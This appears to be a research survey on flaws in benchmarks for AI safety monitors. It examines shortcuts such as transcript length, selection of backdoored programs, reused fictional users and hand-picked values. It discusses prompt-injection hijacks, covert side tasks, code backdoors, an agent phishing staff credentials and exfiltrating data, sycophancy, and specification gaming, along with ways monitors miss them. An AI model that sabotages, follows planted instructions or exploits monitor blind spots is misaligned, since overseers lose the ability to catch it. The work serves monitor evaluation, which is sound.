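The baseline flagged partial hijacks less often than negatives, so at this threshold it detected them worse than random flagging would. The 55.4% catch rate depends mainly on how many full hijacks the test set contains. With equal numbers of the three kinds, the baseline would have caught 40%. A monitor with a respectable average may likewise catch one easy kind of attack and miss the rest, so the catch rate for each kind should be reported alongside the average.

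Pinjari and Saint-Germain got a weak result from six features, which cannot establish their conclusion that nobody can solve the benchmark without modelling the sequence of steps. In their own check, they also found a much stronger shortcut in the details of the fictional users.

The baseline relied most on outside recipients. These are partly legitimate evidence, since an agent that steals data has to send it somewhere. But the cue's strength is also partly an artifact, because the model that wrote the transcripts included outside recipients even in attacks that didn't need them. They appear in 57% of the attacks meant to steal data and in 50% of those meant to cause direct harm, for instance by deleting something.

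The number of steps contributed little. Pinjari and Saint-Germain drew a target length of three to eight steps for every transcript, and attacks averaged 5.9 steps and ordinary honest runs 5.4. But the templates constrain the shape of the attacks. A delayed execution needs at least five steps: an ordinary one, the planted instruction, another ordinary one, the harmful action and a final ordinary one. A transcript with three or four steps therefore cannot be a delayed execution.

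The position of the planted instruction is also predictable. It is at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks, and at step 2 in all delayed executions and nearly all partial hijacks. A monitor that has to identify the step where an attack began could do well by learning positional rules like those Naagarajan and Streif used for failed runs.

### Counting steps or interactions

A monitor's score on a dataset can also depend on what counts as one case. AgentHarm-Traj contains 731 steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps, and the 125 benign ones average 1.65. If every step counts equally, the average harmful interaction affects the score more than four times as much as the average benign one.

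Demirkiran and Ernstberger scored TS-Guard both ways. The catch rates and false-positive rates below can be calculated from their published figures, as can the scores a monitor would get by flagging everything if each interaction had equal weight.

| | Steps count equally | Interactions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on unsafe cases | 72% | 37% |
| Catch rate | 97% | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 42% |
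| TS-Guard's F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| F1 for flagging everything | 0.836 | 0.535 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls sharply even though its error rates hardly change. When unsafe cases have less weight, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, which lowers F1. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the proportion of unsafe cases, rises slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. TS-Guard's advantage over flagging everything also grows, from 0.07 to 0.18. So the F1 of 0.902 looks better mainly because most steps in the dataset are unsafe.

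In 57 of the 72 harmful interactions, some segment identifiers occur more than once, which never happens in the benign ones. Some harmful interactions may therefore contain repeated material or several runs, so the figure of 7.29 steps does not show that harmful runs are longer.

The right unit depends on the claim. Counting steps shows how often a monitor will interrupt an agent, and counting interactions shows how many harmful requests it will catch. In LinuxArena, the Opus monitor caught 42.9% of attacks when it could flag 1% of honest runs. On a slightly larger set of attacks, its expected catch rate was 78.5% when it could flag 1% of honest actions. The second limit allows far more false alarms, because 1% of 12,494 actions is about 125 flagged actions across 200 runs, while 1% of the runs is only two.

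### When misbehaviour makes a run longer

*Think Fast* (2026) reports that a successful attempt at the ordinary task in SHADE-Arena takes about 25 turns. The covert task, such as copying a secret key to an outsider, usually needs extra actions. A monitor that detects these actions is working as intended, and the length they add is a consequence of the misbehaviour.

Mou and colleagues provide some evidence of how large this effect is. They ran agents on AgentDojo with and without TS-Guard, which in this experiment gave the agent feedback before a risky action. For GPT-4o, the feedback cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 56.2% to 1.2%, and the average number of steps from 6.4 to 3.8. Mou and colleagues attribute the shorter runs to agents no longer pursuing the attacker's goals. But GPT-4o also completed more of its users' tasks, so the feedback may have shortened the runs in other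 ways.

The result for Qwen2.5-14B is easier to interpret, because the share of user tasks it completed hardly changed. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 1.8%, and the average trajectory shortened from 5.7 steps to 4.8. If prevented attacks explain the whole reduction in length, each successful attack added about six steps.

Honest runs also vary in length. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark of attacks on agents, found that longer runs are associated with harder tasks. A GPT-4o agent completed every user task with a run length of two, but only 23.6% of those with lengths above ten. A long run may therefore only indicate a difficult task.

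To see how these two sources of length combine, suppose that honest runs have normally distributed lengths with standard deviation σ, and that a covert task adds δ actions to a run. Ranking runs by length then gives

AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the covert task adds five actions and the ordinary tasks are all similar, with σ = 2, the AUROC is 0.96. If the ordinary tasks vary as much as real work might, with σ = 20, the same five actions give an AUROC of 0.57. So even where length is legitimate evidence, a benchmark's builders can make it look far more useful than it would be in deployment by choosing tasks of similar size.

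Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the same agent on the same main tasks, with and without a covert side task, and counting only the actions that serve the main task. If those counts match, the extra length comes from the side task. If they differ, either the side task is changing how the agent does the main task, or something else about the instructions or the setting is changing the length. This count is feasible because Hollinsworth and colleagues have already used a language model to label each action in SHADE-Arena and BashArena as serving the main task or the side task.

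A second comparison adds honest runs in which the user asks for an extra, harmless task about as large as the attack's. If length distinguishes the attacks from ordinary honest runs but not from these, it reflects the amount of work. Attacks do involve extra work, but a monitor that flags it has to recognise that nobody asked for it.

In AgentDrift, runs in which the agent received a harmful instruction but did not follow it averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 5.4 for ordinary honest runs and 5.9 for successful attacks. This is consistent with harmful actions making runs longer, but the evidence is weak because a model wrote the whole transcript to a requested length.

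Comparing runs of similar length can show that a monitor has information other than length, as it did in LinuxArena. It cannot show whether the effect of length comes from the pipeline or from the misbehaviour, because it removes that effect in either case.

### What forcing equal lengths would destroy

Giving the positives and negatives the same length would stop a monitor from telling them apart by length, but each way of doing it has a drawback. Cutting every transcript off after a fixed number of steps may remove the harmful action and leave a positive that contains no misbehaviour. Removing steps from the ordinary task would make the agent look as if it hadn't finished its work. Padding the honest runs avoids both problems, but a monitor may then learn to recognise the padding.

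Researchers can also select runs of similar length. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), which compares ways of combining monitors' judgements, used 25 runs with a covert task and 25 without one. All came from Claude Sonnet 4 and had between 5,000 and 10,000 visible tokens. This removes extreme differences, although runs in one group could still be nearly twice as long as those in the other.

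Selecting runs to match on length also changes which tasks remain in each group. If covert tasks normally add length, the matched attacks will tend to involve short or easy ordinary tasks, and the matched honest runs will tend to involve long or difficult ones. Given the relation between length and completion in *AgentDyn*, the honest group might also contain more failed work. A monitor could then separate the groups by task difficulty, a new artifact in place of length.

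*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark that tests how soon monitors detect a coding agent's misbehaviour, sets the length of each transcript before generating it. It draws a number of steps between 3 and 20 for honest and misbehaving runs alike, then draws the step at which a misbehaving run departs from its task. If the generating model follows these instructions, a monitor can't infer the label from the number of steps or from a fixed position in the transcript. The number of characters per step can still differ between honest and misbehaving runs, as command lengths did in LinuxArena.

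A misbehaving run in *StepShield* must fit its harmful actions into the same number of steps as an honest run, so it either does less ordinary work or does more in each step. Equal lengths suit a test of how early a monitor reacts, but they remove the extra, unrequested actions that a covert task produces in SHADE-Arena. A monitor that is good at spotting such actions would score lower than it should.

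Using a single length for every transcript would also hide how well monitors perform on long ones. Xu varied transcripts from 2 to 64 turns and drew the surrounding turns independently of the label, so length carried no information about it. When he gave seven monitors a pair of transcripts to compare and a rule to apply, two of them lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy between the shortest and longest transcripts, a drop that their results on short transcripts had not predicted. The other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points.

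Adding honest runs that include harmless extra tasks avoids most of these losses. The attacks keep all their actions, and the extra work produces long transcripts among both attacks and honest runs.

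## Clues left by selecting and assembling the cases

Decisions about which cases to keep, which settings to reuse and which values to fill in can separate the positives from the negatives, even if both classes have the same author, nearly the same prompt and the same amount of work.

### Keeping only the flaws that worked

In the public dataset of backdoored programs, a problem supplies a positive to the standard test set only if its backdoor works, which is a sensible labelling rule. The dataset's builders also kept the problems where the backdoor had failed and used the human solutions to them as negatives. According to Debsarkar and Nahata, the backdoor failed in 720 of the 892 test problems that had one, which left 172 positives. Jha (2026) rebuilt this test set to run the 24 published monitors and counts 1,203 negatives in total in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*. The other 483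 presumably come from problems with no backdoor on record.

The label therefore partly reflects how hard a problem was to attack. A flaw has to get past every test, so it is more likely to survive when the problem has few tests. Problems in the positive class average 20.95 tests, compared with 38.85 in the negative class.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 problems have 10 tests and half have 40, and that each test has an independent 5% chance of exposing the flaw. The flaw survives in 60% of the problems with 10 tests (0.95¹⁰) and 13% of those with 40 (0.95⁴⁰). If the failures become negatives, the test set contains:

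| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **10 tests** | 299 | 201 |
| **40 tests** | 64 | 436 |

Flagging every problem that has 10 tests, without examining any programs, flags 82% of the positives and 32% of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.75.

Debsarkar and Nahata's no-code classifier, which uses only facts about the problem, had an AUROC of 0.766 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.800) when they cross-validated it within the test set. It scored higher than 20 of the 24 monitors, the same number that the word-count classifier beat.

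A monitor given only the problem statement and the program has no access to the number of tests, but it can use the statement's length and may be able to estimate the problem's difficulty. Difficulty alone had an AUROC of 0.682 on the full dataset. Jha had checked the two best monitors for faults and found that program length separated the classes no better than chance (0.47). That check was reasonable, but measuring program length could not have revealed a leak in the choice of problems.

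### The same classifier below chance

When Debsarkar and Nahata trained the no-code classifier on problems outside the test set, its AUROC on the test set was 0.298, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The classifier had learned a real pattern, but that pattern runs the other way in the test set, so reversing the classifier's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.702.

The cause is another filter, which the builders had used to exclude problems with very few tests or with nondeterministic tests. Outside the test set, every problem that passed had a working backdoor, so the only available negatives were the 680 problems the filter had removed. Of these, 414 had only two or three tests and 301 had nondeterministic tests; some had both.

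| | Mean tests, positives | Mean tests, negatives | Main source of the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the test set** | 20.95 | 38.85 | Problems where the backdoor failed |
| **Outside it** | 25.3 | 14.8 | Problems that the filter removed |

Every problem in the test set has at least four tests. When they trained only on problems that also had at least four, the AUROC rose to 0.629, higher than that of 14 of the monitors. They could not use the benchmark's own training set for this because it contains both an honest and a backdoored program for each problem, with identical metadata.

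The reversal is better evidence of an artifact than the high score. If having few tests were a sign of sabotage, it would be a sign in both sets of problems. The reversal also means this artifact could lower a monitor's score. A monitor that learned to associate many tests with a backdoor from the outside problems would do worse on the test set than one that ignored the number of tests.

Debsarkar and Nahata recommend choosing the honest examples independently of whether an attack succeeded. For their rebuilt set, they used only problems where the attack had worked and took both programs from each, so a monitor can't use a problem's metadata to tell the classes apart.

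Selection still determines which problems remain, which may affect the floor. Of the 99 problems where Claude Sonnet 5 had produced a working backdoor, 64 also appear in the larger set of attempts. The word-count classifier kept 75% of its advantage over chance on those 64 and 109% on the other 35. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that problems which yield a working backdoor only after repeated attempts may not be typical.

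A filter can also change the mix of attacks. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain built AgentDrift, their software rejected any transcript in which the agent used a tool that its domain doesn't have. The banking agent has no tool for sending messages, but the model kept writing full hijacks in which the agent forwarded information by email. The software rejected 2,160 of the full hijacks written for banking and accepted 256, while every other domain has 720.

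As a result, the domain is a weak clue to the label, since 34% of the banking transcripts are attacks, compared with 46% elsewhere. The effect on catch rates is larger. Full hijacks are the easiest attacks for the authors' six-feature baseline to catch. Even if the baseline caught each kind of attack at the same rate in every domain, it would catch 40% of all attacks in banking and 58% elsewhere, because the mix of attacks differs. A reader comparing those two figures might wrongly conclude that banking attacks are better hidden.

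### Fictional users who give away the label

Each AgentDrift transcript is set in a "world" made up of a fictional user, the user's employer, a date and three or four contacts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain planned 50 worlds for each of five domains, 250 in all. They ran six jobs per domain in parallel, one for each kind of transcript, such as ordinary honest runs or full hijacks. The first job to start was supposed to create the domain's worlds and save them for the others. But in four domains, several jobs started before any worlds had been saved, and each created its own.

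AgentDrift contains 1,141 worlds. The email jobs started late enough to share one pool of 47 worlds. The other domains have between 271 and 293 each, and most of those worlds occur in only one kind of transcript. If a user's name appeared in training, a monitor can often predict from the name alone whether the agent will be hijacked.

To measure this, the authors wrote a predictor that finds each test transcript's world in the training data and predicts the most common category for that world. If the world isn't in the training data, it predicts "benign". The table shows how often it correctly classified a transcript as a successful attack or not.

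| Domain | Accuracy of the world lookup |
|---|---|
| Email | 47.7% |
| Banking | 96.9% |
| Web | 93.3% |
| Coding | 96.2% |
| Medical | 98.2% |
| All | 86.1% |

Always guessing "not an attack" would be right 55.8% of the time, compared with about 73% for the six-feature baseline, which uses information about what the agent did.

The email transcripts are an accidental control, because the same model wrote them under the same instructions but all categories shared the same worlds. The lookup does worse on them than always guessing "not an attack". This is probably because successful attacks are the largest of the four email categories, so the lookup guesses "attack" for most worlds even though attacks make up less than half of the transcripts.

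The tasks show that the fault was avoidable. They came from a pool that existed before any of the jobs began, and 248 of the 250 task templates occur in all four categories.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend two controls and ask anyone who publishes a result on AgentDrift to state which one they used. The first is to replace every name, company and address with a placeholder that keeps its role, such as "a contact" or "an address outside the user's organisation", so that a monitor can still recognise that data is going to a stranger. The second is a group holdout, in which no world appears in both the training and the test data. For the next release, they plan to create one pool per domain before any job starts.

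The holdout prevents a monitor from benefiting from memorised names, but training can still be wasted on learning them. Replacing the names with placeholders prevents this, as long as names in the agent's reasoning and in tool outputs are replaced too. Neither control matters much for a prompted monitor unless its prompt includes examples from the training data.

Reused details cause a similar problem within the transcripts. An address at the invented domain ext-audit.com appears in 28.9% of the planted instructions. Among the hard negatives, which are innocent transcripts written to look suspicious, 75.3% mention $5,000. The authors trace this repetition to the single worked example in each prompt and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns. A trained monitor could learn to treat $5,000 as a sign of innocence, so they also recommend masking amounts and target domains. The audit address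 is a less direct clue to the label, because it can also appear in attacks the agent resisted, which are labelled negative.

### Values picked by hand

In the first version of his benchmark on leaked customer data, Xu wrote two values by hand for each of 40 kinds of personal information, one belonging to the user and one to another customer. The benchmark was meant to show that some leaks cannot be recognised from a single transcript, so neither value was supposed to look more suspicious. Two leading language models, used as independent judges, approved all 40 pairs.

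Xu then compared the values in the 28 pairs where one was larger, later or of a higher tier. The leaked value was the higher one in 25 of them. If the order had been random, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

p = 2 × (3,276 + 378 + 28 + 1) / 2²⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

The numbers in the bracket are the ways to choose three, two, one or no exceptions among 28 pairs. This calculation, called a sign test, uses only the direction of each difference.

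Always picking the higher of the two values as the leak would be right in 89% of these pairs. A monitor that reads a single transcript sees only one value, so the cue is weaker, but Xu notes that a rule based on size alone would still beat chance.

He repaired the benchmark by drawing the values at random, and three of his findings did not survive:

| Finding with hand-picked values | Result after the repair |
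|---|---|
| One model stayed at 50% accuracy whatever help it got | It reached 79% |
| Reasoning made monitors worse | The comparison reversed |
| Models given the user's true stored value reached 90% | They averaged 68.2% |

Only the last of these is the familiar case of an inflated score. The models had seemed to be checking the assistant's answer against the stored value, but part of their success came from the size of the numbers. The first finding shows that a flawed test set can also make a monitor look worse than it is, and the second that it can reverse a comparison between methods. (A fourth claim, that the monitors' shortfall had nothing to do with their capability, fell later for a different reason.)

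### Review by language models

Xu concludes that even unanimous agreement between model judges is not evidence that a benchmark is sound. That seems right for faults of this kind, because each of the 40 pairs was plausible and the bias existed only in the set as a whole. People can miss such patterns too. In a language-inference dataset full of giveaway words, researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels. A model that saw all the pairs at once and was told to look for regularities might have noticed the bias, but that is a different kind of review.

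The opposite error occurred in AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that wrote the transcripts review them against a checklist. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically for the suspicious content they were designed to include. It also rejected 96% of the full hijacks, often for supposedly misordered labels, although a program had confirmed that every label sequence was valid. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 transcripts by hand and found 99.6% correctly labelled.

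Fortunately, they did not use the model's verdicts to filter the data, which would have created a new artifact. Of the successful attacks, 71% contain at least one word from a list of suspicious keywords, compared with 55% of all the negatives, so flagging any transcript with such a word has an AUROC of about 0.58. Keeping only the transcripts that the model approved would have removed nearly all the hard negatives and most of the resisted attacks, which are the negatives most likely to contain these words. Assuming the words are equally common in approved and rejected transcripts within each category, the AUROC would have risen to about 0.69.

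Models may be more useful for finding faults in individual items. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited 50 tasks from a scientific benchmark, 17 of which experts had revised. Each model reported between 43 and 114 possible faults, most often incomplete instructions. Such reports need checking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks by looking for disagreement over the answers. It confirmed 23.8% of the flagged items as label errors and found that 65.4% were false alarms.

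*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single judgement with an agent that investigates a whole benchmark, and covers 168 benchmarks. If such an agent can run code, it could do a sign test or fit a surface baseline itself. The evidence would then be a calculation that anyone can repeat rather than the model's opinion.

### Positives that contain no working flaw

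The dataset of backdoored programs keeps only backdoors that work, meaning that the program gives a different answer from an honest program on the trigger. Nothing checks whether the problem permits the trigger as an input, so 17 of the 172 positives have only a forbidden trigger. The seven positives that fail a public test got through because the dataset's check allows a small relative error, so it accepted 47,610,330 where the right answer was 47,610,390.

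Debsarkar and Nahata confirmed 141 of the positives as real and could not decide on seven. Removing the 24 invalid ones raised the published monitors' AUROCs by a median of only 0.010, but the four best monitors gained 0.017 to 0.025. Those four had already scored the invalid backdoors lower than the real ones, which had reduced their AUROCs because the invalid backdoors were labelled as positives.

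Invalid positives are a bigger problem when researchers compare attackers, because one attacker may produce more of them than another. Debsarkar and Nahata set their Sonnet 5 monitor to flag 2% of the human solutions and measured how many backdoors it caught on the same problems.

| Problems | Older models' backdoors caught | Sonnet 5's backdoors caught | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
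| All 99, before validation | 77% | 37% | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) |
| The 54 where both backdoors are real | 78% | 61% | 0.17 (0.0002 to 0.32) |

Before validation, Sonnet 5 looked like a far more dangerous attacker than the older models, but 40 of its 99 backdoors failed the checks, compared with 14 of theirs. The monitor gave those 40 a median suspicion score of 5 out of 100, compared with 68 for Sonnet 5's valid backdoors. Catching 61% of the 59 valid backdoors and none of the invalid ones would give an overall catch rate of 36%, almost exactly the observed rate.

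Not all of the change from 0.40 to 0.17 comes from correcting labels. Debsarkar and Nahata dropped a problem if either backdoor was invalid, to keep the comparison on the same problems. The 45 dropped problems also contained 31 valid backdoors by the older models and five by Sonnet 5. If those were unusually easy or hard to catch, dropping them changed the difference for a reason unrelated to validity.

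Whether a monitor should flag an invalid backdoor depends on the monitor's purpose. The program does no harm on any permitted input, but a company would presumably want to know that its agent had tried to sabotage something. If the monitor is meant to catch attempts, the low scores are misses, and the comparison before validation helps measure how well it catches them.

The remaining difference of 0.17 depends on how the threshold is set. It is 0.19 if the monitor may flag 1% of the human solutions and 0.08, with an interval that includes zero, if it may flag 5%. It also shrinks, to 83% against 74%, when the threshold is set on Sonnet 5's honest programs instead of the human ones. A Claude Haiku 4.5 monitor, which had written neither set of backdoors, separated both from honest code almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.850 for the older models' backdoors and 0.822 for Sonnet 5's. Sonnet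 5's valid backdoors may be somewhat harder to catch, but 54 problems are too few to establish this.

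## Building matched pairs

Most of the artifacts described so far arise because the positives and negatives went through different pipelines. A matched pair is a positive and a negative that went through the same pipeline and differ only in the misbehaviour. They share the same task, author, prompt, environment and tools, and ideally the same earlier messages. They should also enter or leave the test set together, so that neither is included because of how the other turned out.

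Matching makes P(g | y) in the formula for artifacts the same for both labels. Any remaining difference in a cue must come from P(z | g, y), the effect of the misbehaviour itself. The two cases may therefore still differ in whatever the misbehaviour unavoidably involves, such as the extra commands needed to copy a file. In practice the match is never complete, because something in the pipeline has to make one case misbehave.

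The idea comes from natural language processing. A contrast set contains test items edited slightly to change the right answer, and counterfactual editing uses similar changes to produce training data. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are one example. Agent transcripts are harder to edit than pairs of sentences because each action depends on earlier ones, so a change at step 5 can make step 30 implausible.

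### Edited copies and independent rewrites

An author can write both programs in a pair from scratch, or write the honest one and then edit a flaw into a copy. Debsarkar and Nahata rebuilt their pairs using separate requests, which removed the difference in authors, but the floor for Claude Sonnet 5's programs stayed well above chance. When a model writes a program from scratch, the request can influence every part of it, including names, layout and algorithm.

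Editing holds nearly all of those choices constant. Suppose a backdoor adds 12 words to a program and program lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 words. Ranking all the programs together by length gives an AUROC of only 0.54. But comparing each program only with its own partner gives an AUROC of 1, because the longer one always has the backdoor. A monitor that reads one program at a time can't make that comparison, so the relevant floor for it is the pooled AUROC of 0.54.

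Editing a finished program to make a near-copy can add a special case, but it can't easily produce a flaw that depends on the whole design, such as an algorithm chosen because it fails on large inputs. A test set of near-copies therefore mostly measures whether a monitor notices an added branch. Writing the two programs separately allows both kinds of flaw, but it raises the floor.

Editing only the positives can itself introduce an artifact. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe TraceSafe, a benchmark whose builders changed one step in each of about 1,080 harmless agent transcripts, and every changed transcript is harmful. A monitor could score well on such data by detecting a step that doesn't fit its surroundings. The fine-tuned models that found injected errors by looking for missing reasoning had learned this kind of shortcut. An obvious remedy is to give the negatives harmless edits of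 similar size, made by the same editor.

### Transcripts that share a beginning

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into small requests that each look harmless. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tool results. In one transcript, the agent announces at message 25 that it will send a fake IT notice to a company's staff. It collects the passwords that come back and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the company's financial data to the attacker.

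The benchmark marks the first announcement of a harmful act and the first announcement of the final goal. Pramod and colleagues cut 548 harmful transcripts at each of these points and at a random turn in between, then had Gemma add a refusal at each cut. This gave 1,644 "refusal twins". In 206 transcripts, there was no turn in between, so the random cut is the same as one of the others. A twin is identical to its source up to the cut, so a monitor can't distinguish them by the user's requests, the topic, the tools or the author's style.

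They tested two kinds of monitor, both of which read the whole conversation so far. One rates the intent behind the tasks, and the other rates only the agent's latest action. The AUROCs below are for monitors that also run on Gemma 4.

| Negatives | Monitor that rates the tasks | Monitor that rates the action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless tasks | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Twins that refuse at the first harmful act | 0.59 | 0.83 |
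| Twins that refuse at the final goal | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The two monitors look equally good when misbehaviour is compared with ordinary tasks. The twins, which are refusals of the same requests, show that the first monitor was responding mainly to what the user had asked for. It gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, while the other monitor gave them 1. Each refusal briefly names the concern, such as fraud, because the prompt that produced it required this. A monitor asked about the intent behind the tasks apparently treats the named concern as confirmation.

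The last row is an unfair test because a twin cut at the final goal still contains the earlier harmful acts. In the example above, the agent would have stolen passwords and broken into an account before refusing. The transcript would still count as a negative, even though a monitor would be right to flag it.

Twins cut at the first harmful act are better negatives, but whether they are harmless is sometimes debatable too. The monitor that rates actions flagged 47% of these twins, always before the labelled act, at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of ordinary tasks. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags on harmful transcripts and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the fake notice or searching for someone's credentials. Preparation isn't harm under their rules, but a company might well want to see it.

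The labels were also provisional. Claude Opus 5 later relabelled the transcripts without seeing the original labels, and it placed the first harmful act at a different message in 294 of the 548 sources, usually a slightly later one. In another 42 it found no concretely harmful act, so those sources may not be valid positives.

The twins have two artifacts of their own. One is that every twin ends in a refusal, so a monitor trained on these data could learn to treat refusals as signs of innocence. A prompted monitor may instead treat them as signs of guilt, as the scores of 9.3 show. The same artifact can therefore raise one monitor's measured performance and lower another's.

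The other artifact is length. A twin is shorter than its source because it stops at the cut. The benchmark scores a transcript by its most suspicious message, so the source has more chances of a high score. Some of the 0.83 may therefore come from length.

The paper's main results include no surface baseline, though a count of messages would be an obvious one here. Pramod and colleagues did check whether showing Gemma the user's harmful goal while it wrote the transcripts had leaked clues into them. They regenerated 50 transcripts without showing it the goal. The monitor that rates the tasks flagged 40 of the new transcripts and 42 of the old ones. However, in 34 of the 40 new transcripts it flagged, the first flag was on a user message, and the user's messages were the same in both versions. The result is therefore weak evidence about clues in the agent's own messages.

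The benchmark's second part avoids runs that end on a refusal. It uses AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent reads a planted instruction. Gemma then continues each run in up to three ways: the agent obeys and finishes the user's task, obeys and abandons the task, or refuses and finishes the task. The planted text therefore appears in both classes. On this part, the monitor that rates the tasks had an AUROC of 0.52, and the one that rates actions had an AUROC of 0.985.

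This is strong evidence that the first monitor doesn't check whether the agent obeyed. The 0.985 is harder to interpret, because the prompts for the two classes differed. Pramod and colleagues told the obeying agent never to mention the planted task after completing it. They also regenerated 426 of the harmful transcripts with a rule that the agent must act on the planted instruction first. The harmful action's fixed position and the agent's unexplained silence about it afterwards could both help a monitor tell the classes apart.

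### Negatives that look suspicious

Difficult negatives are useful even without a matching positive. AgentDrift has 1,500 resisted attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction, refuses it and returns to its work. These are meant to stop a monitor from treating planted text as proof of a hijack. AgentDrift also has 1,500 hard negatives, which contain no planted text but include legitimate content that resembles an attack, to stop a monitor from relying on suspicious content.

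How well the resisted attacks test whether a detector checks the agent's behaviour depends on how many of the negatives they make up. All 5,536 successful attacks contain a planted instruction, and so do the 1,500 resisted attacks among the 7,000 negatives. A detector that recognised planted instructions perfectly but never checked whether the agent obeyed them would catch every successful attack and flag 21% of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.89. If it also flagged every hard negative, its AUROC would be 0.79. If the resisted attacks were the only negatives, its AUROC would be 0.5.

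A monitor that relies on the shortcut can therefore score well even on a benchmark that contains the right negatives, because ordinary cases outnumber them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend reporting the false-positive rate separately for each kind of negative, which solves this problem. Their surface baseline, the six-feature classifier, flagged resisted attacks nearly twice as often as ordinary honest runs.

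These negatives are also less closely matched than the refusal twins. The same model wrote every transcript, but under different instructions for each category, so each category can have its own incidental patterns. For example, the sum of $5,000 appears in three quarters of the hard negatives. Refusals probably also reveal the label. AgentDrift's rules allow only one planted instruction per transcript, so an agent can't refuse one and obey another, and any transcript in which it refuses planted text is a negative. Adding attacks in which the agent does both would remove that clue.

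Another kind of suspicious negative is an agent that follows a harmless instruction from a third party. As Pinjari and Saint-Germain note, AgentDyn showed that a defence can do well on older benchmarks by ignoring all third-party instructions, although in practice most of them are helpful. A monitor could use the same shortcut by flagging any agent that follows a third-party instruction.

### Values assigned by a coin

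To repair his benchmark on leaked customer data, Xu used a method that provably removes every clue in a single transcript. He gave each of the 40 kinds of personal detail a pool of four interchangeable values. A program draws two different values from the pool and uses a fair coin flip to assign one to the user and one to the other customer. The honest transcript states the user's value, and the leaking transcript states the other customer's.

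There are 12 equally likely ways to assign two of the four values, A, B, C and D, to the two customers. The user has A in three of these, and the other customer has A in three. An honest transcript therefore shows A with probability 1/4, and so does a leaking one. The same holds for B, C and D, so the two classes have the same distribution. The total-variation bound then implies that no monitor that reads one transcript can have an expected balanced accuracy above 0.5.

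The proof requires that the rest of the transcript depend only on the value shown. If a language model wrote the surrounding text and was told which cases were leaks, the text could contain clues to which were which, and the guarantee would fail. The guarantee applies to the random process, so a particular set of 80 transcripts may be slightly uneven by chance.

Xu's surface baseline is the 20-line program that checks whether a value is in the right pool. He ran it on a graded series in which the leaked value comes from another field's pool with probability λ. Because the pools don't overlap, the total-variation distance is exactly λ. The program reached the highest possible score at every level of λ, which is 0.5 when λ is zero.

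Pairs that nobody can tell apart are a good control, though they can't show how well a monitor reads a transcript. If a monitor reliably beats chance on them, something is wrong with the test. They can also show whether extra information helps. Xu's monitors averaged 50.4% when he told them to imagine a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. They scored 90.0% when he actually ran it and gave them the result with a rule for comparing the two runs.

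The best possible score with more runs is easy to calculate. If the assistant is leaking, each run shows a random value from the pool of four. The leak goes unnoticed only if all k runs happen to show the same value, which has probability 4 × (1/4)ᵏ = 4¹⁻ᵏ. An ideal monitor never flags an honest assistant, so

balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × 4¹⁻ᵏ

This gives 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. Monitors that compared only the requested detail scored 88.4% and 99.3%, which matches the ideal to within sampling error.

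### How AutoMonitor-Bench made its pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, pair each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a benign one for the same task. This fixes the topic and the difficulty, but the other parts of the match vary with the kind of misbehaviour:

| Kind of misbehaviour | Pairs | Where the two responses came from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 586 | Two answers to a harmful question that people had already compared, or the secure and insecure versions of a program from an earlier dataset |
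| Sycophancy and bias | 481 | One model, with and without a misleading hint |
| Specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how the task is scored) | 438 | Three models, all given a prompt with a loophole |

The pairs built from human comparisons have uncertain labels, because a person can prefer one answer when both are harmful or both are harmless. If both are harmful, a monitor that flags both will seem to have raised a false alarm on the preferred answer.

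In each sycophancy pair, the same model wrote both responses. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if that model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it. This is a sensible way to establish that the hint caused the error, but it also means that every positive example has a wrong answer and every negative example has a right one. A program with an answer key would separate all 481 pairs without checking for sycophancy.

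Prompted monitors evidently didn't benefit fully from this shortcut, since DeepSeek-V3 missed 33% of the sycophantic responses and Qwen3-14B missed 49%. The shortcut could still inflate the scores of monitors that are good at mathematics. Adding ordinary mistakes as negatives or including hints that happen to be right would break the link.

Mentions of the hint are a second clue to which responses are misbehaving, because the benign responses came from runs without the hint and have no reason to mention it. In the published example, the misbehaving response repeatedly refers to an answer that the model saw in the metadata. This is good evidence of misbehaviour, but a model that noticed the hint and rejected it would also mention it, so responses of that kind would make better negatives.

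The specification-gaming pairs are better in this respect, because both responses come from prompts that contain the loophole. But the responses were generated by GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and the paper doesn't specify that both responses in a pair came from the same model, so which model wrote a response could still be a clue to its label.

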